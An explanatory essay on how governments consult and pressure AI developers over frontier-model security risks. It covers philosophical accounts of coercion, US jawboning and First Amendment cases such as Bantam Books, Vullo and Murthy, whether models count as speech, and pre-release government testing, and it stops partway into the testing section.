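# Government consultation with AI companies on security risks, and when advice becomes coercion

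## Consultation, requests, threats and orders

In June 2026 Amazon, which rents out computing power and resells other companies' AI models, said of its dealings with officials that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks." Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly just told senior US officials that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $13 billion by GeekWire's count. About a day after Amazon's first call, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the government put the model under export controls so broad that all its users lost access. Amazon's statement left open whether officials had asked for its view or Amazon had volunteered it.

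Contacts like these are one of the main ways governments deal with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. No US federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing one. Officials therefore ask questions, pass on advice, request delays and sometimes issue legal orders under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Some of this is ordinary cooperation and some is pressure, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a phone call.

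### Why governments ask, and what companies want

Officials ask AI companies about security risks because the companies know things that governments do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an information asymmetry in which developers hold critical information about their systems that outsiders lack, and keep much of it private. For example, researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but an official who has not seen the data cannot easily tell whether a developer filtered it. Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping such information private, including intellectual property, competition and model security.

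*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, argues that without some information from inside the laboratories, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until after its release. Public benchmarks are not enough, since they often miss important capabilities and nobody has a reliable way to turn a score into a level of risk. The paper therefore recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, with protection for employees who speak up. Where reporting is not mandatory, the government has to ask companies for information and learns what they choose to tell it. It can also ask cloud companies, which host other firms' models, so their security researchers have both the access and a commercial reason to look for weaknesses.

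In return, companies want confidentiality for what they hand over and some idea of what the government will do next. For example, the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (the June order), called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can let the government examine a highly capable model for up to 30 days before other selected organisations get it. The developer gets confidentiality, protection for its intellectual property, and a say in choosing the "trusted partners" who receive early access. Agencies may also share their classified assessment of the model's hacking abilities.

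Two law professors, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported an earlier draft of this scheme but conceded that giving officials a say in choosing the partners lets them pick winners and losers. Another weakness is that companies may share less with the government if it punishes them for what it learns. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the Fable 5 order could discourage developers from being open with the government. In that case, however, the damaging information came from Amazon, not Anthropic.

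### Six kinds of exchange

The best way to tell these exchanges apart is to ask what happens to the company if it says no.

In a consultation, a government asks for information or views and attaches no penalty to the answer or to silence. An official who asks a cloud company what its researchers have found in a new model is consulting it. Advice is a recommendation that the recipient can ignore without consequences from the adviser. Both governments and companies can give it. A cloud company may advise a government that a model's safeguards are weak, and an agency may advise the developer to strengthen them before launch.

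A request asks a company to do something without naming a consequence. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An offer promises the company something better than it would otherwise have, as when an agency promises classified test results to a developer that grants early access. A threat promises something worse, such as when an official tells a developer that it will lose its government contracts unless it withdraws a model.

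An order is legally binding. The directive Anthropic received on June 12, 2026 was an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

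Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to leave them worse off than they would otherwise be, or than they are entitled to be. Philosophers disagree about whether lawful enforcement counts as coercion. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener contrasts "moralised" views, on which only illegitimate proposals coerce, with views on which coercion includes both a robber saying "give me the money or I will shoot" and a police officer saying "drop the gun or I will shoot". The second kind of view suits export orders better because it allows an order to be both coercive and right, and treats its justification as a separate question.

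### Nozick's baseline

Most modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version with six conditions. With an official as the coercer, a developer as the target and the release of a model as the act in question, they run as follows:

1. The official aims to keep the developer from releasing the model.
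2. The official communicates something to the developer.
3. The message indicates that, if the developer goes ahead, the official will bring about a consequence that makes release less attractive than holding back.
4. The developer believes it.
5. The developer does not release the model.
6. Part of the developer's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Condition 5 has the odd implication that no coercion has taken place if the developer defies the official, however threatening the conversation was. Some later writers, including Grant Lamond, avoid this by distinguishing completed coercion from a coercive attempt.

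Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his article, gives the example of an employer who announces that the firm will close if the staff vote for a union. The announcement is a warning if the employer would close anyway and only wants people to know, and a threat if the employer has committed to closing in order to deter the vote. It is disputed which of the two it is when the employer would close anyway but truthfully announces this in the hope of swaying the vote. Similarly, an official who tells a developer that export rules will cover its new model is giving a warning if the rules would apply regardless, and making a threat if the official would invoke them only to stop the launch.

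Distinguishing threats from offers requires a baseline. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave them worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. A robber's victim would rather hand over a wallet than be hurt, and people who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than before, so the salesman is making an offer.

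It is hard to say what counts as normal. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since it improves on that, but a threat if the baseline is what the slave is entitled to, which is no beatings at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case, but then an electricity company would be coercing a customer by proposing to cut off the supply over unpaid bills, since the customer would prefer free electricity. Under Alan Wertheimer's more influential test, a proposal is coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

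Suppose a department bans a model on Monday, and on Friday its head proposes lifting the ban if the developer accepts government testing of its next model. If the developer refuses, the ban stays. By Friday the ban is the normal state of affairs, so on that baseline the proposal is an offer. But if the developer was entitled to sell the model all along, the department is threatening to keep withholding something it had no right to take. If the ban was justified, the proposal is an offer on either baseline. Whether the proposal is a threat therefore depends on whether the ban was justified on Monday, which a transcript of Friday's conversation would not show.

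David Zimmerman suggested a baseline that takes the proposer's own interference into account. In his example, an employer offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. Without the interference the person could leave and do better, so Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. Friday's proposal is coercive by the same test, since without the bar the developer would be selling its model. The Stanford entry responds that any coercion lies in blocking the boats, and the offer merely profits from it. The difference may be only verbal for the developer, but on this view anyone who wants to challenge the decision has reason to challenge the bar rather than the terms for lifting it.

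The government later lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that the company "has agreed" to look for and address security risks and to collaborate on future releases. If the government lifted the restrictions in exchange for that agreement, whether it made an offer or a threat depends on whether Anthropic was already entitled to sell Fable 5, which could be argued either way. The June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models, but Rozenshtein, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the restrictions, probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

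### Complying without a threat

Companies can also give way when nobody has threatened them. The figures that follow are invented. An agency asks a developer to postpone a launch and says nothing about what will happen otherwise. The delay would cost $20 million. If the government barred the model altogether, the developer would lose $300 million. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that a refusal leads to a bar, and assume for simplicity that agreeing removes this chance. Refusing then has an expected cost of $300 million × *p*, and a developer that cares only about expected cost does better to comply when

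300*p* > 20, that is, when *p* > 20/300, or about 7 percent.

With a 10 percent chance of a bar, the expected loss from refusing is $30 million, and the developer delays. With a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is $15 million, and the developer launches. The threshold is the cost of complying divided by the cost of the penalty, so a small chance of the penalty is enough to secure compliance with an inexpensive request. If the delay cost only $3 million, a chance just above 1 percent would be enough. Complying may also not remove the risk entirely. If a 3 percent chance of a bar remained after the delay, the expected cost of complying would be $29 million and the threshold would rise to almost 10 percent.

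A developer can make this calculation from what happened to a competitor, even if no official has mentioned penalties. After the Fable 5 order, one person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would not cross the White House. Reason likewise argued that the June order's rejection of licensing means nothing if the authorities can severely restrict an uncleared model after its release. In such a case, Nozick's conditions 2 and 3 are not met because no official has communicated any consequence, but the developer still withholds the model.

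If this sort of pressure counts as coercion, though, every request from a regulator is coercive. An agency with the power to penalise a company can rarely reduce *p* to zero, and a nervous enough company would be coerced by a polite question. Joel Feinberg's account, which measures coercion by the pressure that the target feels, has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this account, someone with a dire fear of being patted on the back can be coerced by the threat of a pat.

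The usual reply is to look at the coercer as well. For Lamond, coercion requires intentional pressure and an intention to set back the target's interests. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, rejects the focus on pressure and asks whether one party is using a power to enforce its decisions on another, as the police can with a citizen. On either account, an agency that asks for a delay and would accept a refusal has coerced nobody, even if the company makes the calculation above and complies. An agency that uses the same words while counting on the company's fear of a ban may have coerced it. The distinction is real, though it can seem a matter of degree, and it is hard to apply in practice because intention is hard to prove when the conversation took place by telephone and neither side kept a record.

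### Jawboning and the steel companies

Officials engage in jawboning when they use informal pressure to get private parties to do what the officials cannot or do not want to order. Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* cites the view that the word entered American politics through President John F. Kennedy's quarrel with the steel industry in April 1962.

United States Steel raised its prices by about $6 a ton, and other large producers quickly followed with almost identical increases. In *The President's News Conference* of April 11, Kennedy (1962) called the increases a "wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest". He then said that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were examining them, that the Defense Department was reviewing their effect on its purchasing, and that members of Congress were planning inquiries.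 He did not say that any of this would stop if prices came down. In the same statement he accepted that price decisions, with narrow exceptions, "are and ought to be freely and privately made".

*President Brought Multi-Faceted Pressure to Bear on Steel Industry Titans* (Rubenstein, 2024) lists further pressure over the next two days: grand jury proceedings, a threat to divert orders to companies that had held their prices, and much private persuasion. Bethlehem Steel gave way on April 13 and United States Steel a few hours later. *Steel Inquiry After Price Retreat* (The Press, 1962) reports that the retreat was complete by the next day, although a Senate subcommittee went on to subpoena cost figures from 12 steel firms, including some that had never raised their prices.

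The episode looks like a coercive threat in Nozick's sense because the government's steps were connected to its demand, even though each step looks defensible on its own. Antitrust lawyers can properly investigate near-identical price rises made at almost the same time, and a government may prefer the cheaper supplier. Kiener describes blackmail in similar terms, saying that reporting a crime is legitimate but threatening to report it unless the criminal does something else puts undue pressure on them. The steel case is milder, since the investigations concerned the prices in dispute. Competition also put pressure on United States Steel, which stood to lose customers by keeping the new price once Bethlehem had gone back to the old one. The speed of the collapse is therefore a poor measure of how much the threats achieved.

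Kennedy told reporters that during the earlier wage talks his administration had asked neither side for a commitment on terms, because that would be "passing over the line of propriety". Lakier, however, refers to an earlier agreement not to raise prices. Kennedy also complained that the companies had not consulted the administration before announcing the price increase.

Lakier argues that businesses often comply with pressure that is far from overwhelming, which fits the 7 percent calculation. Lakier also argues that the law should look to what officials intended. Both arguments concern pressure on speech, where American courts have long disagreed about the constitutional test.

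### The US agencies

Kennedy could draw on antitrust law and the defence budget. For frontier models, the relevant powers and expertise sit in several offices:

- The Commerce Department tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers controls on sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.
- The Treasury has the job, under the June order, of setting up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws; its secretary, Scott Bessent, has also had a large part in the White House's AI policy.
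- The National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy.
- The White House science office, formally the Office of Science and Technology Policy, advises the president on science and technology.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, helps to build the classified test of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models are capable enough to fall under the June order's voluntary framework.

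The request to OpenAI came from the National Cyber Director's office and the science office, neither of which has the power to bar a model. But Commerce had used export controls against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, so a company that receives a request from the White House can be expected to consider what Commerce might do when it estimates the chance that its model will be barred.

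## How US courts tell persuasion from coercion

For about sixty years, American courts have worked on a narrower version of Nozick's problem. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, but officials have sometimes got around it by pressuring a bookseller, a bank or a website when they could not ban the speech themselves. Judges call the permitted kind of pressure persuasion and the forbidden kind coercion. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which briefs members of Congress, reports that courts admit the line is not always clear and often consider all the circumstances when drawing it.

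### The Rhode Island commission

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature set up a commission to combat juvenile delinquency. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone. It voted on which books and magazines were unsuitable for minors, and sent sellers and distributors notices that listed 106 titles. Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recounts that the commission thanked the recipients for their cooperation in removing the titles. It added that the local police chief had the same list, and that the attorney general would act on its behalf "in case of non-compliance". Police officers visited some recipients a few days later to ask what they had done. Nearly all of them withdrew the titles, often immediately.

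Four publishers sued over the commission's notices. Rhode Island's highest court ruled that the notices did not restrain speech, because anyone could ignore them without breaking a law, and a bookseller whose stock was not obscene had no reason to fear prosecution. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and that the commission had set out to suppress the books and succeeded.

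Advice with no legal force could be unlawful partly because of the recipients' position. Lakier quotes a 1954 law review comment on similar notices, which pointed out that a bookseller sells many titles and loses little by dropping one, while an obscenity trial could bring a heavy fine, a short jail term and a reputation for corrupting children. A developer deciding whether to postpone a launch must likewise weigh a small loss from complying against the larger harm that could follow from refusing.

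Brennan's other reason was that the scheme bypassed the courts. A prosecutor who charges a bookseller has to prove that the book is obscene, but the commission proved nothing and did not explain what was wrong with each title. The Court therefore did not ask whether any of the books were obscene, or weigh the harm to publishers against the state's interest in preventing youth crime. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that distributors could defend their books before a judge without unusual hardship.

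Brennan wrote that officials may consult privately with a distributor before bringing a case if they genuinely mean to help the distributor obey the law.

Lakier gives a later example of how little pressure such businesses need. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, warned radio stations about songs that glorified drugs, and a few weeks later its staff circulated a list of 22 such songs. Stations across the country stopped playing them without any further action by the agency. Steelmakers were harder to influence because lower prices cost them money. Within a year of giving way to Kennedy, they had all raised their prices again.

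### The insurance regulator and the NRA

The Supreme Court returned to the subject six decades later, in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The case concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. In October 2017 Vullo began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. The policy broke state law because it covered intentional crimes and because the NRA promoted it without a licence. Vullo then widened the inquiry to other NRA-branded policies, many of them underwritten at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

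On February 14, 2018, a gunman murdered 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Thirteen days later, Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's. By the NRA's account, Vullo told them that she and Governor Andrew Cuomo wanted to use their powers to weaken the NRA. She went through a range of technical violations in the market for such policies, including some unrelated to the NRA. She said her agency would be "less interested" in pursuing those if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

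In April Vullo sent guidance letters to the insurers and financial institutions she regulated. She cited the public backlash against the NRA, praised companies that had cut ties with it, and "encouraged" the recipients to review their own ties and take "prompt actions" to manage the risks, including reputational ones. A press release the same day urged companies to join those that had already ended their arrangements with the group. In later settlements, three firms admitted violations, paid fines of $7 million, $5 million and $1.3 million, and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones.

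The NRA sued, and Vullo asked the courts to dismiss the case. At that stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so no court had found that the Lloyd's meeting went as the NRA described it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, sided with Vullo. On May 30, 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the NRA. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court held that the NRA had done so.

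### The four factors

The Second Circuit and several other appeals courts use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. The Second Circuit said the last factor is perhaps the most important.

The wording and tone of the guidance letters, taken alone, favour Vullo. She encouraged rather than demanded, and the Second Circuit found her language even-handed. But the Supreme Court read the letters together with the private meeting a few weeks earlier. Advice to manage "reputational risks" sounds different to a company whose regulator has just listed its violations, and the press release made clear how she wanted companies to manage those risks.

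Vullo's authority counted heavily against her. She could open investigations, bring civil charges, refer cases for prosecution and negotiate settlements with large fines, far more than the Rhode Island commission could do. Sotomayor wrote that a small New York group would reasonably worry more about a strongly worded letter from the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan than about one from a school board in another state.

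The evidence of how the recipients took Vullo's actions comes from Lloyd's and from Lockton, which administered the policies. Minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded that the investigation had turned guns into a regulatory, legal and compliance matter. Lockton's chairman allegedly called the NRA to say that the firm was ending their relationship because it feared losing its licence. This evidence is not clear-cut, because the call came two days before Vullo met Lloyd's and other companies were dropping the NRA at the time over public anger about Parkland. However, Vullo had already been investigating Lockton for months.

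The letters mentioned no penalty, and at the Lloyd's meeting Vullo allegedly offered leniency. The Court held that this made no difference, because "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way" are equivalent under the Constitution. The question would have been harder under the philosophers' baseline. Lloyd's had no right to escape penalties for real violations, so a promise to overlook them would leave it better off than it was entitled to be, which looks like an offer rather than a threat. The Court did not need to settle that, because an official may not use enforcement power to get speech suppressed, whether she threatens penalties or offers leniency.

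Two justices added cautions. Neil Gorsuch wrote that the factors are only guideposts and that the Second Circuit had gone wrong by considering the allegations separately. Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since all law enforcement involves some. A plaintiff must also show how the coercion injured speech, and insurance policies, unlike books and billboards, don't themselves carry speech. Jackson thought the case might fit better as a claim of retaliation, in which an official punishes someone for speaking. An official can defeat such a claim by showing that she would have taken the same action even without the speech.

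Despite the NRA's win in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the Second Circuit dismissed the suit in 2025 because of qualified immunity, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless the law they broke was already clearly established.

### Pressure through an intermediary

Vullo targeted the NRA's insurers rather than the NRA itself. Sotomayor warned that this approach lets officials reach organisations they have no direct power over, and that it works well because intermediaries care less about the speaker's message than the speaker does.

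The main precedent was *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015). Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, accused the classified advertising website Backpage of facilitating sex trafficking and wanted to shut down its adult section. He wrote to Visa and MasterCard, citing the federal money-laundering statute, and urged them to stop processing Backpage's payments. His staff then told the companies by telephone that the sheriff would praise them at a press conference if they cut ties by that night, and would point out their links to sex trafficking if they did not. Employees at one company thought this looked a lot like blackmail, and both companies cut ties with Backpage.

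The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, ruled against Dart even though he had no power to prosecute the crimes he mentioned and the card companies' executives denied that he had coerced them. The court compared his method to killing someone by cutting off their oxygen supply instead of shooting them. It also said a threat can be unlawful even if the official could never carry it out and the victim ignores it.

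AI developers also depend on intermediaries. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, so an official who wanted a model off the market could call that company instead of the developer. The cloud company has many other products and often holds large government contracts. *Backpage* would help the developer only if the official was trying to suppress speech, which is much less obvious for a model than for a website of advertisements.

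### Why informal contact is hard to challenge

Lakier finds that the direct targets of official pressure rarely go to court, since the same officials may later decide on their mergers, audits or licences. Visa and MasterCard did not sue Dart, and the insurers did not sue Vullo. People whose speech is suppressed have more reason to sue, but they usually do not know what an official said, or even that an official contacted the company. The NRA could make some of its allegations only because it had a confidential source.

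*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which the Supreme Court decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, made such suits harder to bring. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued officials at the White House, the FBI, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other agencies for pressing platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Court ruled against them by six votes to three because they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

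The plaintiffs had shown that officials pressed the platforms and that the platforms removed posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, wanted evidence linking particular officials' pressure to the removal of particular plaintiffs' posts. Showing that the pressure made removal more likely was not enough. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, a court order about future conduct, they also had to show that the pressure was likely to continue. Platforms also remove posts for their own reasons, so both points are hard to prove without internal messages, which plaintiffs normally get only after a judge has let the case proceed.

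Under *Vullo*, an official can break the law by making a threat even if the threat fails. But after *Murthy*, a speaker who was not the direct target must show that the threat led to the restriction of their own speech in order to have standing. Lakier reads *Murthy* as not placing this burden on direct targets, because their injury is the attempt to interfere with their own choices. So a developer that received a threatening call would probably have standing, but if its cloud partner received the call, the developer would have to prove that the call caused the partner to remove its model.

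Another obstacle is that Congress has never authorised people to claim damages from federal officials for violating their First Amendment rights, as federal law allows against state officials such as Vullo. A company that gave in to pressure from a federal official once, and does not expect it to happen again, may have no remedy to seek in court. Lakier suggests that Congress create a right to damages, and that officials, companies or both be required to disclose these contacts. A 2023 House bill would have required federal officials who seek the removal of lawful posts for law enforcement or national security reasons to report the details to Congress.

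### Intent or force

Lakier argues that after *Bantam Books* the lower courts came to use two incompatible tests. Some courts asked only what the official intended, while others also asked whether the official had used enough force that the target could not reasonably refuse.

Two billboard disputes show the difference. In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), the Staten Island borough president wrote to a billboard company about a religious group's anti-gay signs. He called them unwelcome and reminded the company that it derived "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards in the borough. He had no regulatory power over the company, but the Second Circuit let the case go forward because a jury could find an implied threat. In *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984), officials of a Pennsylvania town urged a bank to remove billboards from its land and mentioned possible legal procedures. The bank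 hoped to develop the land, and its manager testified that he wanted to stay in the council's good graces. The Third Circuit, another appeals court, dismissed the case because the town had used far less government authority than Rhode Island had.

Lakier reads *Vullo* as settling the matter in favour of intent and setting a categorical rule: officials may never use threats or promises to get private parties to suppress speech, no matter how small the threat is, whether it works, or whether the Constitution protects the speech. Her main argument for such a strict rule is practical. Judges cannot easily measure how much pressure an official applied, because telephone calls, unlike laws and regulations, leave no public record. A company can also nearly always find another reason for what it did.

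Lakier answers several objections to the rule:

- Vullo argued that it would frighten officials out of ordinary criticism and advice. Lakier replies that officials may criticise a company as harshly as they like if they attach no penalty or reward to its response. They can protect themselves by explaining the legal basis for their advice and the limits of their powers. She concedes that some regulators may still keep quiet, and that companies would then know less about their legal risks.
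- The Third Circuit worried about the freedom of businesses to go along with what a community wants. Lakier answers that the First Amendment protects a company's own judgement about what to publish, and has no reason to protect a decision to trade that judgement for official favour.
- Following Harlan, one can say that companies ought to stand up for themselves. Lakier agrees that they bear some moral blame, but thinks the law should protect speech in a world where they mostly do not.

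It is more doubtful whether the Supreme Court adopted the rule at all. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* points out that Sotomayor wrote approvingly of the Second Circuit's four factors. She also said the Court was breaking no new ground, and she listed *R.C. Maxwell*, without criticising it, among decisions that weigh similar factors. Lakier herself expects that some courts may confine the ruling to its facts. Her reading follows from the principle that officials may not do indirectly what they cannot do directly, but a judge who prefers to keep asking about force can also find support in the opinion.

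Lakier thinks the position an official holds does not settle whether a request is coercive. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, found that Senator Elizabeth Warren had not coerced Amazon by warning it of possible legal consequences for promoting a book she considered COVID-19 misinformation. It reasoned that one senator could not wield the government's power alone. In the case that became *Murthy*, the Fifth Circuit, based in New Orleans, treated politely worded FBI requests as coercive because they came from the FBI. Lakier thinks both courts should have looked harder at what the officials said and what discretion they had. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, almost any security agency's request to an AI company would be suspect, while under the Ninth Circuit's, almost no request from a member of Congress would be.

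### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Plaintiffs won their clearest victory since *Vullo* on April 17, 2026, in *Rosado v. Bondi*. Facebook and Apple had removed platforms where people shared information about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) operations, and the platforms' creators sued Pam Bondi, the former attorney general, and Kristi Noem, the former homeland security secretary. A federal judge held that the Justice and Homeland Security departments had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing the companies, according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026).

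The plaintiffs got past *Murthy* largely because the officials had spoken publicly about contacting the companies. Officials who had done the same thing quietly would have been much harder to sue. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge noted that Facebook and Apple changed their positions and removed the content immediately after the government contacted them, and that the officials publicly took credit. Bondi had told Fox News Digital that her department reached out to Apple "demanding" the removal of an app called ICEBlock. The judge relied on such statements to find that the officials had demanded removal rather than requested it.

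In 2025 federal judges in Washington also ruled for three law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey, which had each sued over an executive order President Donald Trump issued about them. The government appealed. Lakier counts the orders as part of an effort to make firms choose different clients and cases. Because the orders were public, the firms did not have to reconstruct a private conversation to challenge them. They were also willing to sue, unlike most targets. Several other large firms made agreements with the White House instead.

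### Whether an AI model is speech

All these cases concern speech, so an AI developer can rely on them only if the government is trying to suppress speech. A model's output and the model itself may differ in whether they count as speech.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with claims of deceptive business practices because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Lakier said that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not allow him to threaten an investigation to change how chatbots discuss the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School agreed that the companies had a strong legal position, but doubted that this would matter if they preferred to appease officials. None of the companies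 publicly objected at the time. Missouri had been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, where it complained of similar pressure.

Both professors assumed that a chatbot's answers count as speech, but that is not settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbot was speech. One argument for protection is that developers choose how their models discuss contested subjects, as an editor does, and that users have a right to receive the result. The argument against it is that no person intends to say any particular sentence a chatbot produces.

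The nearest precedents for the model itself come from the 1990s, when the government required an export licence to post strong encryption software on the internet. Three appeals courts considered whether source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech:

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion in order to rehear the case, and never did, so it does not bind anyone.
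- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that what a program does can still justify regulating it.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The code was speech, but the order was aimed at what the program did and not at what it expressed.

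Model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, fit this reasoning badly because people don't write them by hand or read them as programmers read source code. The *Bernstein* panel explicitly declined to rule on code that only machines can read. A developer that publishes its weights can argue that researchers study them and that it is sharing knowledge. That argument is weaker for a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. Even a court that accepted a model as speech might follow *Corley* and require the government to show that its restriction serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. Concern that a model can break into computer networks would probably meet the first requirement, so the dispute would be about how broad the restriction was.

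A developer may not need to win this argument, because the insurance in *Vullo* was not speech either. The claim there rested on the allegation that Vullo went after the insurance to punish the NRA's views. An official who restricts a model because the company criticised the government is open to the same claim, whether or not the model counts as speech. Anthropic argued retaliation when it sued over the Pentagon's 2026 decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The First Amendment rule probably doesn't apply to an official who asks for a delay because of a model's hacking skills and would have asked any other company for the same, even if the request comes with a threat.

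### Claims that do not depend on speech

A developer can also challenge an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies operate, even if no speech is involved. The Act requires courts to set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's legal authority or is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which roughly means that the agency gave no adequate reason for it.

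But this review normally covers only final agency action, a completed decision with legal consequences. In 2012 the appeals court in Washington held that even formal warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration to sellers of ear candles did not qualify, because they left the sellers' legal position unchanged. A telephone call asking a developer to wait is even less likely to qualify. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from this kind of review. A company can still argue that the department went entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court in 2025 likened such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

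Companies can invoke the Constitution's guarantee of due process even against export orders. It generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before taking someone's property. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the government had ordered a Chinese-owned company, on national security grounds, to give up wind farms near a naval site. The appeals court in Washington held that the company should first have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. A developer could ask for the same before the government ordered its model off the market.

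Informal pressure has also occasionally led courts to find a due process violation. In 1959, four years before *Bantam Books*, Pennsylvania's highest court found that officials who had pressured a cinema had violated its property rights without due process. An AI developer that agrees to postpone a launch would have more trouble making this claim, because the government can argue that it took nothing and the company chose to wait.

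## Government testing of unreleased models

Most consultation over frontier models does not involve the courts. In its most regular form, a developer lets government evaluators examine a model before its public release, and the evaluators report their findings to the developer. Two offices do most of this work, and neither has the power to stop a release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology department.

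The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can test for national security risks because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. In the CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'*, Gold quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who gives the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A company could run that test only if officials first shared the classified information with it.

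### From promises to access

In July 2023, seven AI companies made commitments to the Biden White House, including internal and outside testing of their models before release. Sixteen companies had made the commitments by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The commitments did not give the government access to any model.

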